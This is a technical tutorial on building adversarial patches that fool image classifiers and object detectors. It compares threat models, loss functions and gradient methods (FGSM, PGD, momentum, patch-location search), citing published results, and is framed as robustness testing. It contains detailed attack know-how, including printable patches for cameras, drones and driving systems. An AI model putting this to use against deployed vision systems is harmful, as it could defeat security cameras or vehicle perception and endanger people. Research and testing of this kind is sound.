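# Optimising adversarial patches: gradient methods, particle swarms and reinforcement learning compared

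## What an adversarial patch is and what the attacker is allowed to see

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of an image, that makes an image-recognition model give a wrong answer. An optimisation program starts with random colours or a plain block, repeatedly alters the pixels inside the region, and keeps the changes that push the model towards a mistake. An attacker can then paste the finished pattern into a digital image, or print it and stick it on something in front of a camera.

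The best-known adversarial patch, and the first to be called one, is a printed sticker from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the new picture "toaster" with 99% confidence. They designed the sticker to work in any scene, whereas other researchers had already fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames but had to make each pair for one wearer.

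People who test models use patches to measure robustness, which is how well a model keeps giving right answers while someone tries to mislead it. Their choice of optimiser depends first on how much of the model they can see.

### The patched image

The patched image x' follows from the original image x by one formula:

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·δ

M is the mask, an array as high and wide as the image that holds 1 for each pixel the patch covers and 0 for every other pixel. δ is the pattern, and the multiplication is done pixel by pixel, so the patched image takes its value from δ where M is 1 and keeps the original pixel where M is 0. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the patched image this way. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) gives the same formula alongside the one for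 an older kind of attack, x' = x + δ, in which δ is faint noise spread over the whole image.

A noise attack may change every pixel, but only slightly. A typical limit is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice. A patch attack leaves most pixels unchanged but may set the rest to any value.

The optimisation problem now has two unknowns, the colours in δ and the mask. The colours vary smoothly, so gradient methods handle them well, but the mask either covers a pixel or doesn't, so the patch can't be moved by a fraction of a pixel. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to search for the position by random trial. According to Chen and colleagues, even attackers with full access to the model usually fix the patch's shape or place in advance, because searching over everything takes too much computation.

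Most results concern images of 224×224 pixels, the size that many classifiers take as input. A 20×20 patch covers 0.8% of such an image, a 40×40 patch 3.2% and a 50×50 patch 5.0%. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the optimiser has to set 1,200 values for the smallest of these patches and 7,500 for the largest.

### Logits, scores and gradients

A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 for "banana", "toaster" and "cat" become scores of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01.

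The loss is a single number that measures how far the attack still is from its goal. Its gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls when that value changes a little. An attacker who has the gradient knows which way to nudge all 1,200 values at once, while one who lacks it has to find out by trial and error.

### What the attacker can see

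*From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks and defences, sorts the field by the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's goal, the properties of the patch, and the task of the attacked model. It divides attacks by knowledge into white-box and black-box, and black-box attacks into those that query the model and those that rely on a stand-in model. A tester needs a finer division, because a query can return very different amounts of information.

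An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. The company that trained the model has this access, and so does anyone who has downloaded an open-source model, as *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, points out. The attacker can use gradient descent on the patch's pixels or any other optimiser, since they can also read the model's scores and labels.

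A customer of a cloud image-recognition service has score access if the service returns a confidence score with each label. Each image the attacker submits, together with the scores returned, counts as one query. The service doesn't return a gradient, but the attacker can estimate one by submitting slightly different patches and comparing the scores. Other optimisers don't need this gradient. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidate patches towards the best ones the group has found so far. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to place or fill the patch and rewards it when the attack makes progress. Random search tries a change and keeps it if the loss falls, and evolutionary methods combine and mutate good candidates to make new ones.

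A phone app that names the plant in a photograph but shows no confidence score gives an attacker label-only access. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that this is the realistic case, because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. The reply stays the same until the label flips, so the optimiser cannot tell which of most trials came closer to succeeding. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by covering most of the image with a piece of another picture, large enough that the label is already wrong. An evolutionary search then shrinks the piece for as long as the label stays wrong, using the patch's area in place of the missing score.

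Losing access to scores can greatly weaken an attack designed to use them. Croce and colleagues built Patch-RS, a random-search patch attack, for score access. Chen and colleagues ran it on the classifier ResNet-152 with substitute scores made from labels alone. It produced a wrong answer on 55.4% of images with patches covering about 10% of the image, and a chosen wrong answer on 0.1% with patches covering about 24%. Their own label-only method reached 100% on both at about the same areas. Because Patch-RS was not designed for this setting, the comparison reflects the lost information more than the quality of the method.

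Finally, an attacker may be unable to submit anything to the model, as with a shop's security camera whose output never leaves the building. The attacker then needs a surrogate, a model of their own that resembles the hidden one, and optimises the patch on that, normally with gradients. Whether the patch transfers, meaning it also works on the hidden model, depends on luck and on how closely the two models resemble each other. When Brown and colleagues tried their sticker on a commercial phone app they had not designed it for, it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

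The four levels do not form a strict order. An attacker with a surrogate sees none of the hidden model's replies but may know a good deal about its training data or design. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls such partial knowledge "gray-box" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. A report that says only "black-box" therefore omits details the reader needs about what the attacker knows.

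### Any error or a chosen one, one image or all of them

A targeted attack must make the model give a particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Models trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, choose among 1,000 classes, so 999 of them count as success for an untargeted attack.

Attacks succeed much less often when they must produce a particular wrong class. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on the classifier ResNet-50 with a patch area of about 1% and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Patch-RS succeeded on 88.2% of images when any error counted, but on only 10.8% when the error had to be a randomly chosen class. The paper's own attack, which scatters thin bars over the image instead of using one solid patch, fell from 92.8% to 31.8%. However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a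 guide to testing defences, notes that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted run. The results can differ because many untargeted attacks lower the correct class's score, while targeted attacks raise the score of another class.

The other distinction is between image-specific and universal patches. The attacker optimises an image-specific patch for a single picture, so it can exploit whatever is in that picture, and the attacker can often choose the best spot to cover. A universal patch has to work on pictures not used in the optimisation, usually at positions the attacker does not choose. Brown and colleagues therefore maximised the average log-probability of "toaster" over many images and over random positions, scales and rotations of the patch, a technique called expectation over transformation. The patch may still fit the training pictures too closely.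 *IPG* (2025), which proposes a faster way to generate varied patches, describes this dependence on the training images as a fault of the usual procedure.

Universal patches need to be larger than patches made for a single image. In their targeted tests, Croce and colleagues used 40×40 patches for single images and 50×50 patches for universal ones. Brown and colleagues also write that their universal patches had to be significantly larger than what suffices for a single image. They mention earlier work in which changing one pixel of a 32×32 picture, 0.1% of the area, was enough for most images, but that attack was untargeted as well as specific to one image, so the contrast overstates the effect of universality.

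The query budgets also differ. Croce and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 queries per image in the targeted image-specific test and 100,000 in total for a universal patch, which anyone can then reuse without further queries.

### Success rate, queries and patch area

Three numbers describe the outcome of a patch test. The success rate is the share of test images on which the attack reaches its goal within the query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed. The query count is the mean or median number of queries used, though papers differ on how to count failures. The patch area is the share of the image's pixels that the mask covers.

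A success rate means little without the patch area and the number of queries. An attacker with unlimited area can always succeed by replacing the whole photograph with one of something else. In Chen and colleagues' tuning runs on ResNet-152, every setting succeeded on all the images, but smaller patches took more queries. When their untargeted search kept 5 candidates at a time, it used 769 queries on average and ended with patches covering 16.5% of the image. With 30 candidates, it used 4,164 queries and reduced the area to 8.1%.

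The number of queries matters because attackers may have to pay for each one, and because a service can flag a long run of nearly identical pictures. Attacks now need far fewer queries than they used to. In 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* described black-box attacks with more than 100,000 queries as not unusual, whereas NIST now says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Both were mainly describing noise attacks, but patch attacks can now succeed with few queries too. On VGG16, Gupta and colleagues' bars, covering about 1% of the image, caused an error on every image after an average of 231 queries.

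"Success" needs a definition when the model is an object detector, which locates and labels several things in one picture. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, count an attack as successful only if the confidence of the image's top class drops by at least 0.25 and ends no higher than 0.10. They sensibly argue for always reporting success together with patch area and number of queries, but their own query figures are hard to reconcile. For what appears to be the same setting, the paper gives a median of 49 calls in one place and 1,079 queries in another. IBM HEART's *Patch Attack*, a guide from a software library for robustness tests, compares the model's accuracy before and after the attack. This is simpler, but the accuracy after the attack doesn't separate images the model got wrong because of the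 patch from images it would have got wrong anyway.

### Why a tester runs both kinds of optimiser

Most testers work for whoever trained the model and have its weights, so gradient attacks are the natural place to begin. NIST analyses white-box attacks mainly to see how well a system withstands the worst-case adversary. A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has and more, so in principle it should never do worse.

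Some models have gradients that are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions, even though images close to the original would fool them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes a weak model look strong. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) described the gradient attacks available at the time as fast but brittle, and attacks using scores or labels as fairly reliable but slow. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends running at least one attack without gradients and one that uses only labels. It considers either of these beating the white-box attack to be strong evidence of masking.

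Croce and colleagues faced a related problem with two classifiers of handwritten digits that were considered robust. They had full access to both, but each prediction involved so much internal computation that obtaining gradients was impractical. Earlier attacks that changed 12 scattered pixels had produced error rates of at most 31% on one model and 28% on the other. Random search, also changing 12 pixels, raised these to 55% and 51%.

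Leaving out the gradient attack is just as risky. On an ordinary VGG model with 40×40 targeted patches, Croce and colleagues' best score-based attack succeeded on 72.7% of images within 50,000 queries per image, while a white-box attack succeeded on 99.4%. A tester who had run only the score-based attack would have concluded that the model could withstand attacks on more than a quarter of the images, when it could withstand them on almost none.

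## Choosing the loss to optimise: cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner objective

A tester has to choose a loss before running any optimiser. The obvious choice is cross-entropy, which developers already use to train classifiers. For a class with score p it equals −log p, so it is close to 0 when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct class, while a targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the class the tester wants the model to output.

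The main alternative to cross-entropy is the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, usually computed on the logits. Its best-known form comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to add faint noise across the whole image, and a patch attack needs only part of their method.

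### The Carlini-Wagner attack step by step

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change δ that makes the model assign the image x + δ to a chosen class t. (Here δ is what the attacker adds to the image, whereas for a patch it is the pattern itself.) An optimiser cannot work with the condition "the model answers t" directly, because the condition is either true or false and has no slope to follow. They therefore replace it with a function f that is zero or less when the model answers t, and minimise

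‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x') = max( max over i≠t of Z_i(x') − Z_t(x'), −κ ).

The first term, ‖δ‖², is the sum of the squared pixel changes. Z_i is the logit of class i, so the difference inside f is the highest non-target logit minus the target logit. If the logits are 10, 2 and 1 and the attacker wants the second class, the difference is 8. It is 0 when the two logits are equal and negative when the target logit is higher.

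The attack stops increasing the target class's logit once it exceeds the highest other logit by κ, so at κ = 0 a tie is enough. Carlini and Wagner normally used 0, because a larger margin requires a larger change to the image, but they also tested whether higher values helped attacks transfer to other models. They trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data and attacked one. As they raised κ from 0 to 20, the share of attacks that also fooled the other classifier rose steadily to nearly 100%.

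The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack fails if c is too small, because the optimiser barely changes the image, but if c is too large the optimiser moves too quickly towards the target class and changes the image more than necessary. On digit images, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner find the smallest workable value by binary search, running the attack repeatedly and lowering c after a success or raising it after a failure. When they compared losses, they used 20 search rounds of 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target.

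The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by writing x + δ = ½(tanh w + 1) and optimising w instead of δ. Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel. They adjust w with Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales the step for each variable according to the size of its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer.

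### What a patch attack keeps

A patch attack does not need the ‖δ‖² term, because the pixels under the mask may take any value. Without that term, there is nothing to balance against the margin, so c is unnecessary too. Removing c also removes the binary search used to set it, so the attack takes one run instead of 20.

The choice of κ matters more for patches than in the original attack, which also minimised the size of the change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes the benefit of the margin loss in that attack: once the target class has the highest score, the loss is 0 and the optimiser only shrinks the change. Without the norm term, an optimiser with κ = 0 stops as soon as the target class scores highest. A patch with such a small margin may fail when the lighting changes or on another model, and a larger margin has no visibility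 penalty for the attacker.

Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to patches. They kept the margin loss, the tanh substitution and Adam, dropped the norm term, set κ to 20 and averaged the loss over many images and random placements. Their printed formula appears to cut the loss off at 0, which would cancel κ, so anyone reusing it should check the code. With patches covering 40% of the picture, the attack fooled an ordinary convolutional network on 31% of images of everyday objects, 2.6% of photographed house numbers and 0.3% of handwritten digits. They didn't run the same attack with cross-entropy, so these figures don't show whether the loss caused the low success rates.

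### How strongly each loss pushes

If a three-class model gives an image logits of 10, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct, the softmax scores are 0.99954, 0.00034 and 0.00012. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is these scores with 1 subtracted from the first, or (−0.00046, 0.00034, 0.00012). The gradient of the margin loss is (1, −1, 0). An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy or lowers the margin, so with either loss it pushes the first logit down and the second up. However, the cross-entropy gradient is about 2,200 times smaller than the margin gradient for the first logit and 3,000 times smaller for the second.

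For a single image this often does no harm, because many attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, not its size. They fail when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to 0, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes as a failure of cross-entropy. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's score rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the others by about 17.

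Carlini and Wagner showed that one defence, defensive distillation, depended on this rounding. It trains a second model on the softened scores of the first, and it had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It also raised the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 in the undefended model to 482, so the gradients that earlier attacks used rounded to 0. With the margin loss, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image.

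A universal patch has a different problem, because the optimiser averages the gradients of many images before each step. Suppose a second image has logits 3, 2 and 1. Its correct class has a score of 0.67 and a cross-entropy gradient of −0.33, about 730 times that of the first image. If the logits of both images respond about equally to the patch, the first image, on which the model is confident, contributes almost nothing to the average, and taking the sign of the average doesn't restore its contribution.

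The table shows the size of each loss's gradient as an attack moves an image from the correct class to the target class. The gradient is with respect to the correct class's logit for untargeted cross-entropy and the target class's logit for the other losses.

| Logits (correct, target, other) | Untargeted cross-entropy | Targeted cross-entropy | Targeted margin, κ = 0 | Targeted margin, κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
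| 10, 2, 1 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 10, 1 | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |

Untargeted cross-entropy gives the largest gradients on images that the patch already fools and very small ones on images that it doesn't. Targeted cross-entropy has the opposite pattern. Its gradient on an image starts large and shrinks as the patch nears success, so the average gradient comes mostly from images that the patch doesn't yet fool. This suits a universal patch and helps explain why cross-entropy has worked so well for such patches. Brown and colleagues raised the log-probability of "toaster", which is the same as lowering its cross-entropy, and *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) also sums targeted cross-entropy over all the training images.

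*ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a set of ready-made patches for testing classifiers, notes that the same formula gives an untargeted attack if one uses the correct label and reverses the sign, but this also reverses the weighting. The margin loss or a well-chosen target class is therefore safer for an untargeted universal patch.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 digit images. With random targets and the tanh substitution, cross-entropy and the logit margin both succeeded every time, but cross-entropy needed changes about 25% larger. Smaller changes don't benefit a patch tester. A margin computed on softmax scores instead of logits succeeded on only 44% of images, and this result does carry over to patches. This margin's gradient is tiny whenever the model is confident. Carlini and Wagner also attribute cross-entropy's larger changes to a tiny starting gradient, but as the table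 shows, targeted cross-entropy starts with almost the full gradient. Their explanation fits losses that use the score itself, without the logarithm.

The margin loss has weaknesses too. It is a difference between two logits, and *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) warns that the gradient of one can dominate the other and send the attack in a poor direction. Multiplying all the logits by a constant also changes the size of the loss. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* proposes dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 10, 2 and 1 this gives 8/9, and the result is the same if all three are 100 times larger. The paper's attack suite, AutoAttack, runs one gradient attack with this loss and another with cross-entropy. A patch tester can do the same and count the attack on an image as successful if either run fools the model.

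### Keeping pixels in range: tanh or clipping

The tanh substitution slows down pixels that are nearly black or nearly white. If v is the pixel's value, its slope with respect to w is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 at v = 0.99. The same step in w therefore moves the bright pixel about 25 times less. With plain gradient descent, the gradient for w also shrinks by that factor, so the pixel moves about 640 times less. Adam largely cancels this second reduction by rescaling the steps. Optimised patches often contain saturated colours, and a pixel that reaches an extreme early may stay there after the gradient changes sign. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so the starting values should be slightly inside the range.

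The simplest alternative is to take an ordinary step and then set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. A clipped pixel can leave the boundary as soon as its gradient points inwards. Carlini and Wagner object that clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because it changes the pixel without adjusting the momentum. They also tried letting the variables run outside the range and clipping only inside the loss. A pixel far outside the range then has a gradient of 0, so the gradient can't move it back into the range.

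In Carlini and Wagner's tests of the logit margin with random targets, the average size of the change was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss, and all three succeeded every time. Choosing between tanh and clipping after each step therefore made almost no difference, at least for noise on small digit images.

### Smoothness and printability

Attackers who want to print a patch often put other terms where the norm used to be. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

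TV(P) = Σ |P(i, j+1) − P(i, j)| + |P(i+1, j) − P(i, j)|

P(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j of the patch. A low total means a smooth patch, whose pattern is more likely to survive a camera's blur. The non-printability score measures how far the patch's colours are from a list of printable colours. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) adds both to the attack loss, each with its own weight.

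These weights need balancing, just as c did. If the smoothness weight is too high, the optimiser can reach its lowest loss by producing a plain block of colour. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets a lower bound of 0.1 on the smoothness term, so making the patch smoother beyond that point doesn't reduce the loss.

The loss can include a distance term again when the patch has to resemble a specific image. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of patches against a person classifier, penalises the difference between the patch and a chosen picture. Brown and colleagues instead disguised the patch by keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of a starting pattern.

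Lists of printable colours are usually generic, but Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested their own printer in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which came out about 46% less colourful than the originals. They then designed decals for vehicle roofs, to be seen from a drone, using only colours the printer had produced. Using these colours instead of an evenly spaced set of digital colours raised the decals' success rate from 66% to 78% on one segmentation model (a model that labels every pixel of an image), but lowered it from 55% to 43% on another.

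The full set of restrictions weakened the attack much more. Besides limiting the colours, it required smooth areas, no fine detail and a resemblance to an existing design. With a 1.2-metre decal, it cut the success rate on SegFormer-B0, another segmentation model, from 4.2% to 0.1%. A tester who only wants to know how a model performs on digital images should normally leave such terms out, because a weaker attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

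### Losses for object detectors

An object detector proposes many candidate boxes for each image. In many designs every box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object, and a score for each class. The detector multiplies objectness by the class score to get a confidence, discards boxes with low confidence and then removes near-duplicates. To hide a person, the patch must get rid of every box that would reveal them, so lowering the average score isn't enough if one confident box remains.

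The usual loss is therefore the highest objectness score in the image, averaged over the training images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that an early patch attack on person detectors worked better with this loss than with the class score or the product of the two scores. Most later attacks have kept a loss based on these scores. At each step, the gradient comes only from the highest-scoring box in each image, so it switches to another box once that one scores higher.

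Cao and colleagues also tried attacking the position of the boxes. They measured the overlap with the original box by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Minimising IoU alone failed on every image. It fell to about 0.6, but the detector's confidence stayed high. They then minimised the largest product of objectness, person score and IoU among the ten most confident boxes.

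Cao and colleagues counted an image as a success only if at least one person in it had no predicted box touching them. Patches trained on the detector YOLOv2 met this strict standard on 47.5% of images when tested on another detector, Faster R-CNN, compared with 26.0% for an earlier method called T-SEA. The improvement isn't due to the new loss alone, because they also padded some training images to make people look smaller.

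Objectness can saturate just as softmax scores do. Some detectors compute it with a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's slope at an objectness of o is o(1 − o), which is 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. The attacker can avoid this saturation by minimising the log-odds, log(o/(1 − o)), which equals the sigmoid's input.

Shrestha and colleagues tested a switch from the ordinary score to log-odds in attacks on segmentation models. It brought no improvement on SegFormer-B0, where the attack succeeded on 14.7% of vehicles with the ordinary score and 13.6% with log-odds, in one run each. A model built on the Swin-T network was more confident, with typical log-odds of 8.2 for vehicle pixels outside the decal, against 4.6 for SegFormer-B0. The original attack on this model got worse during optimisation and ended at a success rate of 0.5%, hardly better than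 the 0.3% for an unoptimised decal. The rate rose to 5.9% after they switched to log-odds and changed how the optimiser selected ink colours, but because they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the loss.

### The same losses without gradients

Score-based searches also use these losses, but compute only their values, not their gradients. MohajerAnsari and colleagues, for example, attack detectors using only their scores. A search that tries one patch after another on a single image depends only on which patch has the lower loss, so a small gradient doesn't hinder it. The size of the loss does matter when a search averages over many images, or when a reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward built from the scores.

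An attacker with score access can compute the logit margin without seeing the logits, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their softmax scores. For example, log 0.99954 − log 0.00034 gives 8, the same as 10 − 2. This works only if the service returns enough digits. With four decimal places the attacker would calculate a margin of about 8.1, but with two the scores would read 1.00 and 0.00, and small improvements to the patch wouldn't change them.

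## Following the gradient with full access: from FGSM to iterated patch updates

With white-box access, a tester can compute the gradient in two passes through the model. The forward pass computes the loss for the image. The backward pass goes back through the same layers and computes the whole gradient at once, whether it has 1,200 entries or 150,000. The simplest attack uses this gradient only once.

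### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as a way to make faint noise. They replaced the loss L with a straight-line approximation. If g is the gradient at the image x, and η is a small change to the image, then

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The sum is then largest when every ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, so the best change is

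η = ε·sign(g)

Under this approximation, the loss rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the gradient's entries and n is the number of pixel values. Faint noise works because n is very large, even if ε is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the classifier GoogLeNet's answer by moving each value by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. For a linear model the approximation is exact, and *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that no other change within the limit raises the loss further.

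Adapting the method to a patch takes one extra multiplication. Only the pixels under the mask depend on the patch, so the gradient for the patch δ is the gradient for the patched image x' multiplied by the mask M, and the update is

δ₁ = clip(δ₀ + ε·M·sign(∇L(x')), 0, 1)

Here clip keeps every value between 0 and 1. With cross-entropy, an untargeted attack uses the plus sign and a targeted attack uses a minus sign. The tester has to paste the starting patch into the image before computing the gradient, because the gradient of the original photograph describes small changes to the photograph, not to the grey square that covers part of it.

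### Why one step is rarely enough for a patch

Noise that changes each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 image by 8/255 moves them by about 4,700 in total. A 20×20 patch that starts from mid-grey has 1,200 values, each of which can move by at most 0.5, so the total is at most 600. If the gradient entries are about the same size in both cases, the approximation predicts that the patch will have about an eighth of the noise's effect.

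A larger patch makes up much of this difference. A 50×50 patch can move by 3,750 in total, but each of its values moves 16 times as far as in the noise attack, and the approximation holds only close to the starting point. Suppose the loss for a single pixel value v is L = 1.2v − v². At v = 0.5 the loss is 0.35 and the slope is positive, so FGSM raises v. A full step to v = 1 lowers the loss to 0.20, whereas two steps of 0.05 would have reached the peak of 0.36 at v = 0.6. In a real patch, the slope for each pixel also depends on all the other pixels, which are moving at the same time, so the original gradient becomes inaccurate even sooner.

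Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested FGSM with increasingly large steps on the classifier Inception v3, using 50,000 photographs. Even the smallest steps halved the model's accuracy. It then hardly changed until the steps reached 32 out of 255, and fell almost to 0 only as they approached 128, when people couldn't recognise the pictures either. Changing a patch value from mid-grey to black or white is also a step of about 128, but a patch that covers 0.8% of the image can't fool the classifier by making the whole picture unrecognisable.

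Recomputing the gradient at each step helps noise attacks too. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images against Inception v3, and its iterated version succeeded on 100%. Against Inception-ResNet v2, the rates were 55.3% and 99.6%.

Gradient masking can let a weak model pass an FGSM test. According to *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, some defences leave the loss sharply curved close to the training images, which makes FGSM's straight-line approximation of the loss essentially meaningless. A failed one-step attack is therefore very weak evidence that a model can resist patches.

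### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues repeated FGSM with a small step size α and called the result the basic iterative method (BIM). For a patch it becomes

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α·M·sign(∇L(x'ₜ)), 0, 1)

where x'ₜ is the image with the current patch pasted in. The original method also keeps every pixel within ε of the photograph, but a patch has no such limit. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1/255 per step and needed only ten steps for noise of 8/255. At that rate a patch value would take 128 steps to get from mid-grey to black or white, so patch attacks usually take larger steps.

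Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the more general form. After each gradient step, it moves to the nearest point the attacker is allowed to use. A patch's pixels may take any value between 0 and 1, so for a patch this projection is just clipping to that range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) run PGD from several random starting points.

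BIM and PGD are thus nearly the same for a patch, and authors don't use the names consistently. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as a clipped version of iterated FGSM with a random start, although Kurakin and colleagues' BIM already included clipping. Anyone who reports using PGD should therefore also give the starting colours, step size, number of steps and number of restarts.

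Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running total of past gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, has two updates per step:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α·M·sign(gₜ₊₁), 0, 1)

‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it keeps a step with a large gradient from dominating the running total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step, and μ = 0 gives the plain iterated method. Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel is 0.02, then −0.01, then 0.02. The plain method raises the pixel's value, lowers it, then raises it again. The running total is 0.02, then 0.01, then 0.03, so MI-FGSM raises the value at every step.

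When Dong and colleagues attacked four models with access to their weights, adding momentum changed the success rates by no more than 0.1 percentage points, though it raised them on other models. Momentum may help a universal patch more, even with full access, because the patch's gradient changes from step to step with the random choice of images and positions.

### How many steps and how many restarts

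*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) proposes a defence, but first attacks ordinary models using a typical modern setting. The attack runs 500 PGD steps with a step size of 0.05 at each of five random positions per image and keeps the best result. Ten steps can take a pixel value from mid-grey to black or white, so most of the run refines the pattern. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so the attack takes 2,500 of each per image, or 12.5 million of each for the 5,000 ImageNet photographs used.

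With a patch covering 3% of the image, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of the photographs, including those it would have got wrong anyway. Xiang and colleagues also examined why such a small patch is enough. ResNet-50 computes features for many overlapping regions and averages them before classifying the image. For predictions made from individual regions, the patch raised the error rate only from 59.9% to 84.4%. However, it also produced abnormally large values for the wrong class, and a few very large values can dominate an average.

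An attack needs few steps to fool an ordinary model, but the number of steps matters much more against a model trained to resist patches. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) put 8×8 patches on 32×32 CIFAR-10 images. With ten steps and three restarts, an ordinary network's error rate was 96.9%. A second network, trained on images with adversarial patches in random places, had an error rate of 9.1% on clean images, 16.4% after 10 steps, 18.1% after 100, 37.9% after 500 and 57.2% after 1,000. A tester who saw how little the error rate changed between 10 and 100 steps might well have stopped at 100.

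The same experiment compared thirty restarts of 100 steps with three restarts of 1,000 steps, which require the same amount of computation. On the patch-trained network, the short runs produced an error rate of only 33.0%, compared with 57.2% for the long runs. On a network trained with randomly coloured patches, the short runs did slightly better, with 99.4% against 97.5%. Rao and colleagues used both settings in their main tests and counted an image as successfully attacked if any of the 33 runs succeeded.

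In earlier tests with faint noise, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and that 100,000 random starts on the same image ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The slow rise from 18.1% to 57.2% is a good reason not to assume the same of patches.

### Moving the patch

Gradient steps can't move the patch, because its position is discrete. Trying every position is possible but expensive: a 20×20 patch fits into a 224×224 image in 42,025 places, and the best colours differ from place to place. Rao and colleagues alternate between colours and position instead. Their method, location-optimised adversarial patches (LOAP), works as follows:

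1. Paste the patch at its current position and compute the loss and its gradient.
2. Take one signed step on the colours and clip them.
3. Shift the patch two pixels up, down, left and right in turn, and compute the loss for each shift with a forward pass.
4. Move the patch to the best of these four places if the loss there is higher than the loss from step 1. Otherwise leave it where it is.
5. Repeat, and at the end return the patch that reached the highest loss.

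A version that needs less computation tries only one random direction at each step. In both versions, the patch must stay off the central 10×10 pixels, because otherwise the attack could succeed simply by covering the object.

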